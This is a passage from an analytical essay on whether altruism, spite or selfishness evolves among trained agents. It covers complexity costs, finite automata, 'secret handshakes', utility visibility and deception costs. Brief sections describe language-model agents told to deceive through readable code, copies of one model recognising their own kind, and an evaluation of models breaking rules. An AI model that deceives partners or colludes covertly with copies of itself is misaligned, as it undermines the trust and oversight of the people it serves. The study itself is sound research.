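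In this setting, complexity costs prevent altruism. With ε_R = 0.001 and κ = 0.5, a population of R(1/3) has a fitness of 0.4678 per agent. The fixed action B(0.75) replaces R(1/3) because it avoids the 0.001 complexity cost. Lower fixed actions then replace B(0.75) until every agent plays 0.667 and has a fitness of 0.4444, a drop of about 23 times the complexity cost that B(0.75) avoided.

Fixed actions displace spite by the same argument, but here the population ends up with higher fitness. At κ = −0.5 with the same cost, a population of R(−0.2) has a fitness of 0.1553. Its members all play 0.417, so B(0.417) can replace them. Fixed actions then move down to 0.4, where everyone has a fitness of 0.1600.

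### Flexibility that nobody uses

The altruists lose because they no longer use their ability to respond. When everyone is an altruist with the same weight, everyone always plays 0.75, and an agent that could only play 0.75 would do equally well. Yet the altruists' ability to respond, even unused, deters agents from playing less.

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) found the same difficulty in repeated games. Its players use finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's last move determines which state comes next. Players care first about their average payoff and, if two machines earn the same, prefer the one with fewer states. A machine that cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects forever, needs one state for cooperating and another for punishing. When two such machines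 meet, neither ever punishes, so each player can drop the punishing state without lowering their payoff. But without that state, the machine cooperates unconditionally, and its partner would do better to defect.

Rubinstein required each player's machine to remain optimal at every stage of play, which rules out permanent mutual cooperation as a solution. He compared the discarded threats to institutions and human abilities that degenerate without regular use. His machines have no utility that counts the partner's payoff, so the result concerns cooperative behaviour. Still, the complexity cost eliminates cooperation as it does in Proposition 2, by removing a response that agents need only when someone deviates.

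Cooperation can survive if players have to use the costly states. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) studies the weaker requirement that each machine be optimal only at the start. It still finds strong restrictions on what players can do in equilibrium, but mutual cooperation remains possible. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) calculates how large the state cost can be before cooperation fails. In its construction, two machines defect for N rounds as a kind of password and then cooperate forever. A machine that defects again later has to repeat the password. Both machines go through the defecting states at the start, so neither player can discard them and still reach cooperation.

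With N = 2 and the usual payoffs (5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector), always defecting against the password machine earns 1, 1 and 5 in a repeating cycle, an average of 7/3. The password machine earns 3 but needs two more states than a machine that always defects. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if the cost per state is at most 1/3, and no other machine can do better. The equilibrium survives an arbitrarily small cost, but Rubinstein's stricter requirement rules it out, because a player who has finished giving the password would want to discard the states that gave it.

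The outcome also depends on which kind of complexity is penalised. Muhammad and Joseph report that when Banks and Sundaram (1990) counted the structure of a machine's transitions as part of its complexity, only play of the one-round equilibrium survived, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means constant defection. In Ho's *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, a simulated population of automata evolved from frequent defection to cooperation. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalised the size of a machine, but not when he penalised how often it switched between states.

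In some models, costs do not favour selfish outcomes. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, used a modified definition of evolutionary stability and found that only utilitarian outcomes, those with the largest total payoff, are viable. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, found that stability requires some agents with fixed behaviour if rationality has any cost, however small. Their conditions also restrict the long-run share of rational players, whereas under Proposition 2 such players disappear.

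*In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) contains the closest parallel to the drift from R(1/3) to B(0.75). It shows that always defecting is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at any positive cost per state. Cooperative strategies can be neutrally stable if costs are small, but they remain open to "indirect invasions". A new strategy that does not punish defection can tie with the residents and spread by chance, and defectors can then exploit it.

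However, stability does not determine how much time a finite population spends in each state. The published version, *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), reports that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and its level without costs, depending on how small the costs are and how large the population is. Similarly, in Proposition 2, if ε_R is tiny and the population is small, chance may matter more than the imitator's advantage, and altruism could last a long time or return repeatedly.

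### Conditional cooperators that survive a cost

If costs remove responses that agents no longer use, a population that always contains some defectors might keep its conditional cooperators. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) gives an example. In its game, a donor can give a partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Conditional cooperators that received help in the previous round help anyone. Otherwise, they help partners with a good reputation and impose a penalty β on those with a bad one, at a cost γ to themselves. They also bear a complexity cost d, which agents that always help or always defect do not.

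If z is the share of conditional cooperators and the rest always defect, the cooperators' advantage in payoff is

G(z) = −(b − c + β + γ)z² + (b − 2c + β + 2γ)z − (γ + d)

The population is at rest where G(z) = 0. If there are two solutions, the larger is stable, and the smaller is the share that the cooperators must exceed to avoid dying out. With b = 3, c = 1, β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, the values that Sasaki and Uchida use in their illustration, the formula gives:

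| Complexity cost d | Share needed to avoid dying out | Stable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 57% |
| Above 0.266 | None is enough | 0% |

A small cost thus lowers the stable share of conditional cooperators without removing them. Agents that always help cannot displace them, because defectors do better than unconditional helpers at the stable mix. Without the rule of helping after being helped, this protection disappears. The cooperators can then eliminate the defectors, after which they no longer need their ability to discriminate. For any positive d, unconditional helpers then replace them because they save d, and cooperation collapses as defectors return.

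These agents follow rules about reputation rather than weighting others' payoffs, so the model does not show that altruistic utility would survive in the same way. It does show that an arbitrarily small complexity cost has its drastic effect only when the population becomes uniform. If a developer kept training agents against varied partners, the agents would keep using their ability to respond.

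### Fixed actions must be believed

A defender of the commitment argument can reply that a fixed action has to meet the same conditions as a visible utility. Suppose an agent announces to an egoist that it will play 0.714. If the egoist believes this, it replies with 0.679. The agent would then earn 0.4464 by keeping its word, but could earn 0.4484 by playing 0.670. An egoist that foresees this will ignore the announcement. An altruist isn't tempted to deviate, because its own utility makes it prefer the high action. But altruism could be faked. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that models with visible preferences are vulnerable to mimics that signal a preference for cooperation and then defect. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that treating utilities as known is a substantive assumption, and their assumption that fixed actions are known is just as strong.

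Even if nobody can see its action, B(0.75) can enter a population of R(1/3) as long as the altruists mistake it for one of themselves. They then play 0.75 as usual, and B(0.75) still saves ε_R. This reply has more force if the altruists can recognise that B(0.75) lacks concern for them but do not believe that it will play 0.75.

If the altruists expect a fixed agent to act as an egoist would, they play 0.727, and B(0.75) earns only 0.460. A fixed agent does best against them by playing 0.682, as they expect. It then earns 0.4649, which is 0.0039 less than the altruists earn with each other before costs. With these beliefs, altruism is stable for any ε_R below 0.0039, so an arbitrarily small cost no longer removes it. But B(0.667) is stable too, since no reply to 0.667 earns more than 0.444 whatever anyone believes. Which of the two prevails would depend on where the population started.

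The other reply is that the result depends on which costs are counted. Rubinstein included the cost of operating a rule and explicitly left out the cost of computing which rules are best. In Proposition 2, computing a best response costs ε_R, while storing a fixed action costs nothing. This seems reasonable for a single game that never changes, but an agent that plays many games would need to store many actions, and adding a cost for each can reverse the result. A fixed action is also poorly suited to a game other than the one it was selected in. Two agents fixed at 0.667 earn 0.444 each at κ = 0.5, but if κ changes to −0.5, they earn zero, while two egoists that compute their best responses earn 0.160 before costs.

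## What happens when utilities are visible, faked or hidden

The commitment argument requires agents to see one another's utilities. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) varied how often they can, in a model in which any utility can arise. Two randomly drawn agents play a game with finitely many actions. Each sees the other's utility with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each utility is in the population. They found the following:

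- With full visibility (p = 1), a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more when played against itself.
- With no visibility (p = 0), a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in real payoffs. Every strict equilibrium, in which any departure costs the player something, is stable.
- With partial visibility, outcomes in which everyone plays one definite action must still be efficient if p is close to 1, and must still be Nash equilibria if p is close to 0. But an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable at p = 0 may be unstable at any p above zero, however small.

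### The secret handshake

The argument for efficiency comes from Robson (1990), who called the successful newcomer's strategy a secret handshake. It works as follows in the externality game at κ = 0.5:

1. The residents are egoists. They play 0.667 with one another and earn 0.4444.
2. A newcomer arrives that can recognise its own kind. When it meets a resident it plays 0.667, as a resident would, so both earn 0.4444 and the newcomer loses nothing by being rare.
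3. When two newcomers meet, both play the efficient action, 1, and each earns 0.5.
4. The newcomers therefore tie with the residents in mixed meetings and do better among themselves. Egoism fails the test for neutral stability, and the newcomers spread.

The same steps work against the moderate altruists of the commitment argument. Residents with α* = 1/3 play 0.75 and earn 0.4688. A newcomer earns the same 0.4688 by playing 0.75 with residents, and earns 0.5 by playing 1 with its own kind. No other weight can invade this population, but the newcomer doesn't act on a weight. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe it as indifferent among all outcomes. Any action is then a best response for it, so it can play a different equilibrium with each kind of partner.

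Only a weight of 1 on others makes a population efficient, and egoists can invade that population. So if agents can see every utility and any utility can arise, no single weight lasts.

An efficient population must deter exploiters, and copying the partner's action is enough to do this. If everyone uses the handshake and a newcomer always plays a, its partners also play a, and it earns a(1 − a/2). This is highest at a = 1, where it equals 0.5, so the newcomer can't gain by playing anything else. The proof in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, by Heller and Mohlin, uses a harsher utility. Its residents are content to play the efficient action as long as the partner does, and otherwise prefer an action that punishes the partner. Neither kind of agent values the partner's payoff, yet agents of each kind treat one another as well as perfect altruists would, so efficient behaviour under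 full visibility is poor evidence of altruism.

The conclusion also depends on what "any utility" covers. Dekel and colleagues allow every ranking of the two players' actions. Heller and Mohlin report that Herold and Kuzmics (2009) also let an agent's utility depend on its partner's utility. Then any symmetric outcome can be stable if it gives each player more than a hostile partner could limit them to. Agents can punish those with a different utility, which can protect an inefficient custom as easily as an efficient one.

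### A barrier that clusters can clear

DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that handshakers are too complex to invade the population. An agent that selects a different equilibrium for each partner has more to compute than one that always best-responds to a single utility, so they give it a complexity penalty ε_H that is larger than ε_R. The fixed action 0.667 then remains evolutionarily stable, because a rare handshaker meets almost only agents that play it, and earns at most 0.4444 − ε_H against them.

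The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it relies on the newcomer being rare. Suppose that handshakers make up a share x of the population. Residents earn 0.4444 whomever they meet. Handshakers earn 0.0556 more than that when they meet each other, so their advantage is

0.0556x − ε_H

This is positive once x exceeds 18ε_H. With ε_H = 0.001, handshakers die out below 1.8 percent of the population and take over above it. The barrier differs between populations because it depends on how much the residents are losing:

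| Externality κ | Residents | Residents' payoff | Extra payoff when two handshakers meet | Share needed if the handshake costs 0.001 more than the residents' strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Selfish play | 0.4444 | 0.0556 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | Altruists (α = 1/3) | 0.4688 | 0.0313 | 3.2% |
| −0.5 | Selfish play | 0.1600 | 0.0067 | 15% |
| −0.5 | Spiteful agents (α = −0.2) | 0.1563 | 0.0104 | 9.6% |

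Complexity thus protects selfish play fairly well where actions harm the other player, because efficient play gains little there, but it offers little protection where actions help. At κ = 0.9, a share of 0.06 percent would be enough.

In biology, a rare mutant usually arises alone, but a developer may copy one trained agent into many places at once, adding a cluster of identical newcomers to the population. Even two handshakers can be enough. In a population of 50 with random pairing, each meets the other with probability 1/49, or 2.0 percent, which is above the barrier of 1.8 percent. If agents met their own kind more often than by chance, the barrier would be lower.

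Handshakers also need a signal that the residents don't already use. Heller and Mohlin note that Wärneryd (1991) and Schlag (1993), among others, found that residents can block the handshake by already using every available message, so newcomers can't recognise one another, or by responding to an unfamiliar message in a way that lowers the sender's payoff.

Even after handshakers take over, their cost ε_H leaves them open to replacement. An agent that always plays 1 earns 0.5 among them without incurring that cost, so it replaces them. Lower fixed actions then replace it until everyone plays 0.667 again. When the cost is positive, selfish play is stable against single newcomers but not against clusters, and the efficient population is not stable even against single newcomers. A population that often receives clusters might therefore alternate between selfish and efficient play.

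In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) identifies the same weakness in a different game and proposes a remedy. Glass proves that unconditional cooperators fall behind conditional cooperators if the population also includes a strategy that refuses to share with anyone who shares with defectors. But such a strategy has to judge how its partner treats third parties, so its complexity cost would presumably be even higher.

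### When utilities are hidden

If nobody can see utilities, altruists with a weight of 1/3 play 0.75 against an egoist as well as against each other. The egoist can then exploit them as it would exploit agents fixed at 0.75, and egoism spreads.

*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) models a population that divides into groups to play, with higher-payoff agents becoming more common. If utilities are hidden and there are many groups, selfish utility is locally stable in essentially any standard environment, meaning that a population close to it returns to it. In a large set of environments it is also globally stable, meaning that selection leads to it from other starting points. The number of groups matters because, with only a few, an agent plays against a sizeable share of its competitors for survival and may gain by harming them.

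Ely and Yilankaya (2001) reached a matching result about behaviour. When utilities are hidden, the overall pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in real payoffs. Agents must therefore play selfishly, but they don't always need selfish utilities to do so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with a weight below 0.25 on its partner's payoff defects exactly as an egoist does. Selection on that game alone cannot remove the weight, which might change how the agent plays another game.

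Heller and Mohlin mention an exception, a model by Gamba (2013) in which unselfish utilities still evolve even though utilities are completely hidden. Agents in that model need only hold beliefs that fit what they have observed, so they can remain wrong about moves that nobody makes.

### Partial visibility

Most real cases will fall between full and no visibility, and the externality game shows how the stable weight changes in between. Suppose that a resident sees a newcomer's weight with probability p, and otherwise assumes that it has met another resident. The resident's expected reply to the newcomer's action then has slope pρ instead of ρ. The earlier argument that the stable weight equals this slope now gives α = pκ(1 + α)/2, so

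α*(p) = pκ/(2 − pκ)

Lower visibility has the same effect on the weight as a smaller externality. At κ = 0.5, the stable weight is 0.333 with full visibility, 0.143 when p = 0.5 and 0.026 when p = 0.1. If selection acts only on the weight, even low visibility therefore supports a small amount of altruism.

The handshake depends on visibility too. Two handshakers now recognise each other only some of the time, and one may cooperate while the other does not. To limit the loss when this happens, they do best to raise their action less far, for example to 0.889 when p is one half. The extra payoff they can expect from meeting each other, before the cost, is then

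p/(36 − 18p)

This is above zero for every positive p, which shows how an inefficient equilibrium can become unstable at any degree of visibility, as Dekel and colleagues found. But it shrinks quickly as p falls, and a small cost can outweigh it. With ε_H = 0.001, handshakers must make up 5.4 percent of the population to avoid losing when p is one half, and 34 percent when p is one tenth. Below a p of about 0.035, they lose at any share of the population.

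The kind of partial visibility also matters. In Dekel and colleagues' model, an agent sometimes learns its partner's utility for certain and otherwise learns nothing. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) considers a signal that may be wrong. If the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable again, no matter how often agents receive it. Selfish play can therefore survive frequent but very noisy signals in cases where rare, accurate ones could destabilise it.

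Heller and Mohlin find that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating goes against a player's own interest, mutual cooperation is not stable for any p below 1. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, these games have no stable population. Tu and Juang extend the model to players drawn from separate populations, and likewise give a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable at any positive p.

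### When agents can fake their utilities

All these models fix the degree of visibility in advance, but selection should also act on the ability to fake a utility. Heller and Mohlin therefore let utilities evolve together with a level of cognitive sophistication. Level 1 has no fitness penalty, and the penalty grows with each higher level. When two agents of different levels meet, the higher one has some chance of deceiving the lower one. A successful deceiver sees its partner's utility perfectly and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If deception fails, or if the two have the same level, each sees the other's utility.

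Whether cooperation survives depends on one number, the effective cost of deception. If level n costs k_n and deceives a level-1 agent with probability q(n, 1), then

c = the smallest value of k_n / q(n, 1) over all levels n above 1

This is roughly what an agent gives up for each successful deception, at the level where it gives up least. Let g be the most an agent could gain by deviating when everyone else plays the efficient action. Heller and Mohlin prove that an efficient outcome is stable exactly when g is no larger than c. The proof covers games that have finitely many actions, no ties between payoffs, and some action that holds a partner below the efficient payoff. No inefficient outcome is stable. In a stable population everyone stays at level 1, because deception brings no net gain.

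In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 2, so cooperation is stable only if the ability to deceive reduces an agent's payoff by at least 2 per successful deception, two thirds of the reward for mutual cooperation. In the externality game at κ = 0.5, an agent that falsely convinces its partner that it will play 1 can play 0.75 and earn 0.5625, so g is 0.0625. If a deceiver succeeds half the time, its ability must reduce its payoff by at least 0.031 for cooperation to be stable. The theorem would apply exactly only if the externality game had a finite set of actions.

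Moderate altruists are less vulnerable to mimicry. An egoist that passes for a resident among altruists with a weight of 1/3 gains only 0.0039, a sixteenth as much, because these altruists ask less of one another and so leave less for a mimic to take.

When deception reduces fitness by less than g, games of this kind have no stable population. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population cycles endlessly between periods when almost everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when agents of different levels coexist and play inefficiently.

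Deception is very powerful in the model because victims never learn to distrust a persuasive story. Weaker deception would presumably make cooperation easier to sustain. But the model also favours cooperation by assuming that two agents of the same level always see each other's utilities, and the paper stresses how much depends on this assumption. It lets handshakers of the same level recognise each other, and the model imposes no complexity cost for treating different partners differently. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore repeat their objection that newcomers who use a handshake should incur a cost for its complexity. For efficiency to emerge and last, recognising one's own kind must have a low cost and imitating it a high one. It is hard to see why the costs would differ in this way, since both abilities depend on modelling other agents.

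### Inferring utility from behaviour

DiGiovanni and colleagues justify the assumption that trained agents can fully see one another's utilities by citing Jordan (1991) and Kalai and Lehrer (1993). These papers show that under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to hold accurate beliefs about one another's utilities and to play a Nash equilibrium. This supports the assumption for agents with a long shared history, but less so for strangers who meet once. An agent that expects others to study its behaviour also has a reason to behave as if it had different utilities while they learn.

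The externality game shows what an observer could work out. Rearranging the best response gives

α_i = (2a_i − 1)/(κa_j) − 1

An observer that knows κ and sees an agent play 0.727 with a partner that plays 0.682 can calculate that the agent's altruism weight is about 1/3. But an agent that always plays 0.727 would look the same. To tell them apart, the observer has to see the agent play with a different partner. If that partner is an altruist with a weight of 1/3, the altruistic agent moves up to 0.75, while the other still plays 0.727.

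Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a similar point for longer games. They assume that each agent maximises its own reward plus a weight times the average reward of the others, and they try to recover the rewards and weights from recorded play. If they observe only one group of agents, many rewards fit the same behaviour, even when the weights are known. If they observe each agent in two sufficiently different groups, they can recover the rewards up to a constant. Not knowing the weights adds no further ambiguity. In the best case three different groups suffice, so one extra agent can be enough.

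In experiments on randomly generated games and a cooking game, the method recovered rewards and weights accurately. When the data did not separate rewards from weights, attempts to construct altruistic agents could produce hostile ones.

The method assumes that agents know one another's rewards and that each agent gives all the others the same weight. A handshaker violates the second assumption, so an observer who relied on the method could misread the agents that matter most for the efficiency argument. The observer can also analyse the whole record afterwards, whereas an agent mid-game has to judge its partner from a few moves.

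This has been hard for language models. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs that form beliefs about their opponent. Because the researchers knew these beliefs exactly, they could check whether a model had inferred them. Telling GPT-5.4 what its opponent believed raised the share of its choices that matched the best available action from 66.7 to 96.3 percent. When it had to infer the beliefs from past moves, its estimates had about twice the error of always answering 50 percent. The model was therefore much better at using information about its opponent than at obtaining it, though the test concerned beliefs instead of utilities, and stronger models have appeared since.

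### Shared weights and published code

Agents built from the same model have the same network weights, the learned numbers that determine their behaviour. If they also have the same instructions and know all this, each could estimate the other's utility by asking what it would do itself, instead of inferring it from scratch. The results of Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, suggest that this would help less than one might expect. They asked language models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, which tested behaviours such as giving in to pushback and breaking rules while using tools. When models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual behaviour. Their answers about capable AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

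The average behaviour of other models was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.53. That may help an agent anticipate a typical partner, but selection on utilities depends on whether agents can detect how a partner differs from the rest. A test of whether agents follow a company's policies was one of the evaluations in which models differed most, and there the correlation was −0.09. A copy could also run itself on similar situations, but when Blandfort and Pawar sampled models' behaviour in newly generated scenarios, the correlation with the original tests averaged only 0.14. Two copies that face exactly the same input can predict each other better, since running the model on that input shows directly what it tends to do.

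An agent's strategy is easiest to see when its code is published. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave language models the source code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and tested whether they could predict if each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names were masked and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

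In another experiment, language models wrote programs for each other to read, and some were told to deceive where it helped. These deceptive agents used feints but did not substantially outscore their opponents. This is some evidence that deception through readable code is difficult, although all the agents came from one model, Kimi K2.

In Glass's tournament, the published strategies are short texts in plain language. One player can split a sum with another or take it all, and a language model makes the choice by applying the first player's text, taking the second's into account. Strategies that shared only with suitable partners did best. The one that always shared came eighth out of nine, ahead only of the one that always took, because four of the nine strategies, including the general conditional cooperator, took everything from it. Visible, unconditional generosity therefore did poorly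 even among mostly cooperative agents.

With the stakes that Glass uses, receiving one share is worth as much as giving up about five, so an agent does much better when others can easily recognise its cooperative intentions. The rules ban secret handshakes, such as keywords that identify a strategy's allies, and the language model carries out each text as written. Agents outside such a tournament could publish one text and follow another. Code has the same limitation unless the reader can verify that the published program is making the decisions.

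Partners may become easier to read as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that more capable models behave more coherently across settings, so an observer needs less information about each setting to predict them. An agent that applies the same weight in every game would also be easier to read, because a partner could learn the weight in one game and use it to predict the agent in the next.

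## The case that costs across many games restore other-regarding utility

DiGiovanni and colleagues' multi-game model keeps the penalty for optimising and adds one for everything an agent has to store. They argue that an agent that plays many games can face a smaller penalty if it stores a single weight on others' payoffs instead of an action for each game.

### One rule or many habits

Each agent now faces a collection of games. A fixed-action agent stores an action for each game and pays ε_P for each distinct one. A utility-maximiser stores one weight α, applies it to every game and computes its best responses. The costs are:

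fixed-action strategy: ε_P × (number of distinct actions)

utility-maximising strategy: ε_R + ε_P

Fitness is the agent's payoff across the games minus this cost. With only one game, the utility-maximiser's cost is ε_R higher, and fixed actions win, as in Proposition 2. With ten games that call for ten different actions, the fixed-action agent's cost rises to 10ε_P, while the utility-maximiser's stays at ε_R + ε_P. The utility-maximiser can use the same weight in every game because the best-response formula combines it with each game's κ.

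One weight cannot be ideal in every game, so the rule survives only if the saving in storage exceeds the loss from a poor fit.

Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, give a different reason why a general method might beat separate habits. Their players take turns in a game with a fixed structure, but its possible outcomes come from a pool that gains a new member every period. Naive players treat each new game as unrelated to anything they have seen. Sophisticated players infer other players' preferences from their choices and use this knowledge in games nobody has played before.

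Sophisticated players have far less to learn than naive players. Suppose two players each choose between two actions, so the game can end in four ways. A pool of 10 outcomes then makes 10,000 possible games, but only 45 pairs of outcomes for a player to rank. Robalino and Robson prove that if the number of games per period grows faster than the pool but slower than its cube, sophisticated players take over. This holds even if sophistication has a small cost in every game. They add that naive players must remember each game, so a memory cost might increase the sophisticated players' advantage. But if new outcomes arrive too slowly, naive players already know most games, and a small cost of sophistication could favour them instead.

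This supports only half of the case for other-regarding utility, because selection favours the ability to learn what others want, but Robalino and Robson's players care only about their own payoffs. The advantage also has a different source in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, where fixed-action agents already have a suitable action for every game and the utility-maximiser's only advantage is that it stores less.

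### What the simulations found

DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of 10 agents that played one externality game a share p of the time and another the rest of the time. Agents started with random weights or random pairs of actions. In each of 30 rounds, every agent drew a random opponent from the population and switched to whatever strategy would do best against it after costs, a procedure called adaptive learning. The probability that an agent switched to a random strategy instead started at 1 percent and fell to zero after about 20 rounds. On average, this happened less than once per run.

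The procedure differs from one in which successful agents leave more copies. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that it describes agents that learn during their lifetimes better than it describes genetic inheritance. It finds strategies that are good replies to one another but hardly tests them against rare newcomers.

They set the cost of optimising at ε_R = 0.00001. In each experiment on weights, they tuned ε_P to roughly the smallest value at which the population almost always ended up as utility-maximisers. These experiments therefore show which weight evolves when storing actions costs enough, and cannot be evidence that utility-maximisers usually win. They produced three findings about the weight:

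- **It follows the externality.** With κ₂ fixed at 0.001 and equal time in both games, a positive κ₁ led to altruism and a negative κ₁ to spite, and stronger externalities led to larger weights.
- **A minority of games can determine it.** When one game had κ = −0.75 and the other κ = 0.05, even a small share of the harmful game made the agents spiteful. Above about 10 percent, raising this share further made little difference. A small share of strongly helpful games had the opposite effect when the other game was weakly harmful.
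- **An equal mix leans towards altruism.** With κ = −0.5 in half of play and κ = 0.5 in the other half, the weight was positive.

A further experiment varied ε_P from 0 to 0.002 for games with κ = −0.5 and κ = 0.5, and measured total payoffs. At ε_P = 0, most mixes of the two games led to selfish play and close to the lowest total payoff. At intermediate values, the population alternated between egoists that best-respond and agents with a fixed action for each game. At ε_P = 0.0015, every mix led to utility-maximisers with a weight on others. Total payoffs were then highest when harmful games made up 70 percent of play or less, but nearly lowest when they made up 90 percent.

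### Where the weight comes from

The commitment argument can be extended to several games by hand, which provides a check on these simulations. In a single game, the stable weight equals ρ, the slope of the partner's response. With several games, the stable weight is an average of their slopes:

α = Σ w_k ρ_k / Σ w_k

where ρ_k = κ_k(1 + α)/2. Each game's influence on the average is

w_k = p_k κ_k² / [(2 − s_k)³(2 + s_k)]

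where p_k is the game's share of play and s_k = κ_k(1 + α). To derive this, suppose a newcomer's weight is slightly higher than the residents'. Its payoff in game k then changes in proportion to w_k(ρ_k − α), and the weight is stable when these changes add up to zero.

The factor κ² explains why a few strongly harmful games can be enough to produce spite. A weight on others changes an agent's action in proportion to κ, and the partner's response to that change is also proportional to κ. A game with κ = −0.75 therefore has 225 times the influence of one with κ = 0.05 from this factor alone. The formula gives a weight of −0.25 when the harmful game is 5 percent of play and −0.27 when it is all of play, which matches the plateau in the simulations.

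The formula also explains why the weight was close to zero when κ₁ was between −0.1 and 0.1. It gives weights of only about 0.05 and −0.05 at the ends of this range, so a weak externality supports only a small weight even in a single game. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that other-regarding utilities carry over well between games only if externalities are strong, but the simulations do not show that the weight carries over badly when they are weak.

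The rest of w_k gives helpful games more influence. For egoists, a game with κ = 0.5 has 2.8 times the influence of an equally common game with κ = −0.5. Agents do more in the helpful game (0.667 against 0.4), so a change in the weight on the other agent's payoff matters more there. When the two games are equally common, the stable weight is 0.154, and spite evolves only if harmful games exceed 74 percent of play. The table gives payoffs before costs. Its last column shows the ε_P above which utility-maximisers survive, derived in the next subsection.

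| Share of games with κ = −0.5 | Stable weight | Payoff of egoists | Payoff at the stable weight | ε_P needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.416 | 0.437 | 0.00045 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.359 | 0.373 | 0.00113 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.302 | 0.309 | 0.00141 |
| 70% | 0.03 | 0.245 | 0.246 | 0.00116 |
| 90% | −0.13 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.00044 |

The formula matches the simulations well but not exactly. At 70 percent, DiGiovanni and colleagues report a weight of 0.0004, whereas the formula gives 0.026. Both weights are small enough that payoffs barely differ from those of egoists.

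The equal mix produces altruism even in a game that would produce spite on its own. With a weight of 0.154, agents that share a limited resource at κ = −0.5 each use 0.388 and earn 0.162. Egoists would earn 0.160, and agents selected only on this game would be spiteful and earn 0.156. When 90 percent of games are harmful, agents instead bring spite into the helpful game and earn 0.435 there, where egoists would earn 0.444.

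Geoffroy and André (2021), in *The emergence of cooperation by evolutionary generalization*, use a similar spillover to explain reciprocity. Helping in return for a reward is beneficial only if others already reward help, and rewarding help is beneficial only if others already respond to rewards, so neither can easily evolve first. Using machine-learning techniques, they built an evolutionary model in which reciprocity emerges if helping and rewarding become general abilities that extend beyond the situations that originally favoured them. Their model covers only cooperation, whereas in the externality games an agent can carry over spite as easily as altruism.

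### How much storing actions must cost

Can an agent with a separate action for each game invade a population with the stable weight? Against residents with α = 0.154 in the equal mix, its best actions are as follows:

| Game | Residents' action | Residents' payoff | Best tailored action | Its payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.4558 | 0.730 | 0.4564 | 0.00066 |
| κ = −0.5 | 0.388 | 0.1622 | 0.438 | 0.1643 | 0.00215 |

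Most of the gain comes from the harmful game, where the residents' altruism suits them least. The average gain is 0.0014. The newcomer pays 2ε_P, while the residents pay ε_R + ε_P, so the residents survive if

ε_P > 0.0014 + ε_R

DiGiovanni and colleagues raised ε_P in steps of 0.0001 and found that 0.0015 was enough for every mix of games they tried. Mixes near 50 percent needed the highest ε_P, as in the table above.

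The same reasoning explains the cycles at lower values of ε_P. Among egoists that best-respond, an agent that always plays 0.714 in the helpful game and 0.429 in the harmful one gains 0.00135 on average, because egoists adjust to its commitments. Once such agents are common, no egoists are left to adjust, and the best strategy is to respond selfishly to the fixed actions. An egoist can do this in both games while storing one number instead of two, so egoists return and the cycle starts again. Fixed selfish actions can persist only if the cost of storing a second action (ε_P) is below the cost of optimising (ε_R).

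In the equal mix, ε_P has to be about 140 times ε_R before a weight on others is stable. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this ratio may look unrealistically large, but they cite David Cooper's distinction between two kinds of cost. Developing a general decision procedure is a one-time cost, which should matter only as a tiebreaker between equally good strategies. Learning a habit for each situation, and recognising when to use it, is a recurring cost that can be substantial.

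The size of the cost matters in Cooper's own model. Binmore and Samuelson's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gave a unique prediction when complexity only broke ties. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, gave complexity a definite cost, and the prediction was no longer unique. According to van Veelen and García, neutrally stable strategies can then support payoffs anywhere from mutual defection to full cooperation if costs are small enough.

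However, Cooper's distinction does not fully justify the ratio. Finding best responses is also a recurring cost for a utility-maximiser, and Robalino and Robson impose a cost on their sophisticated players in every game.

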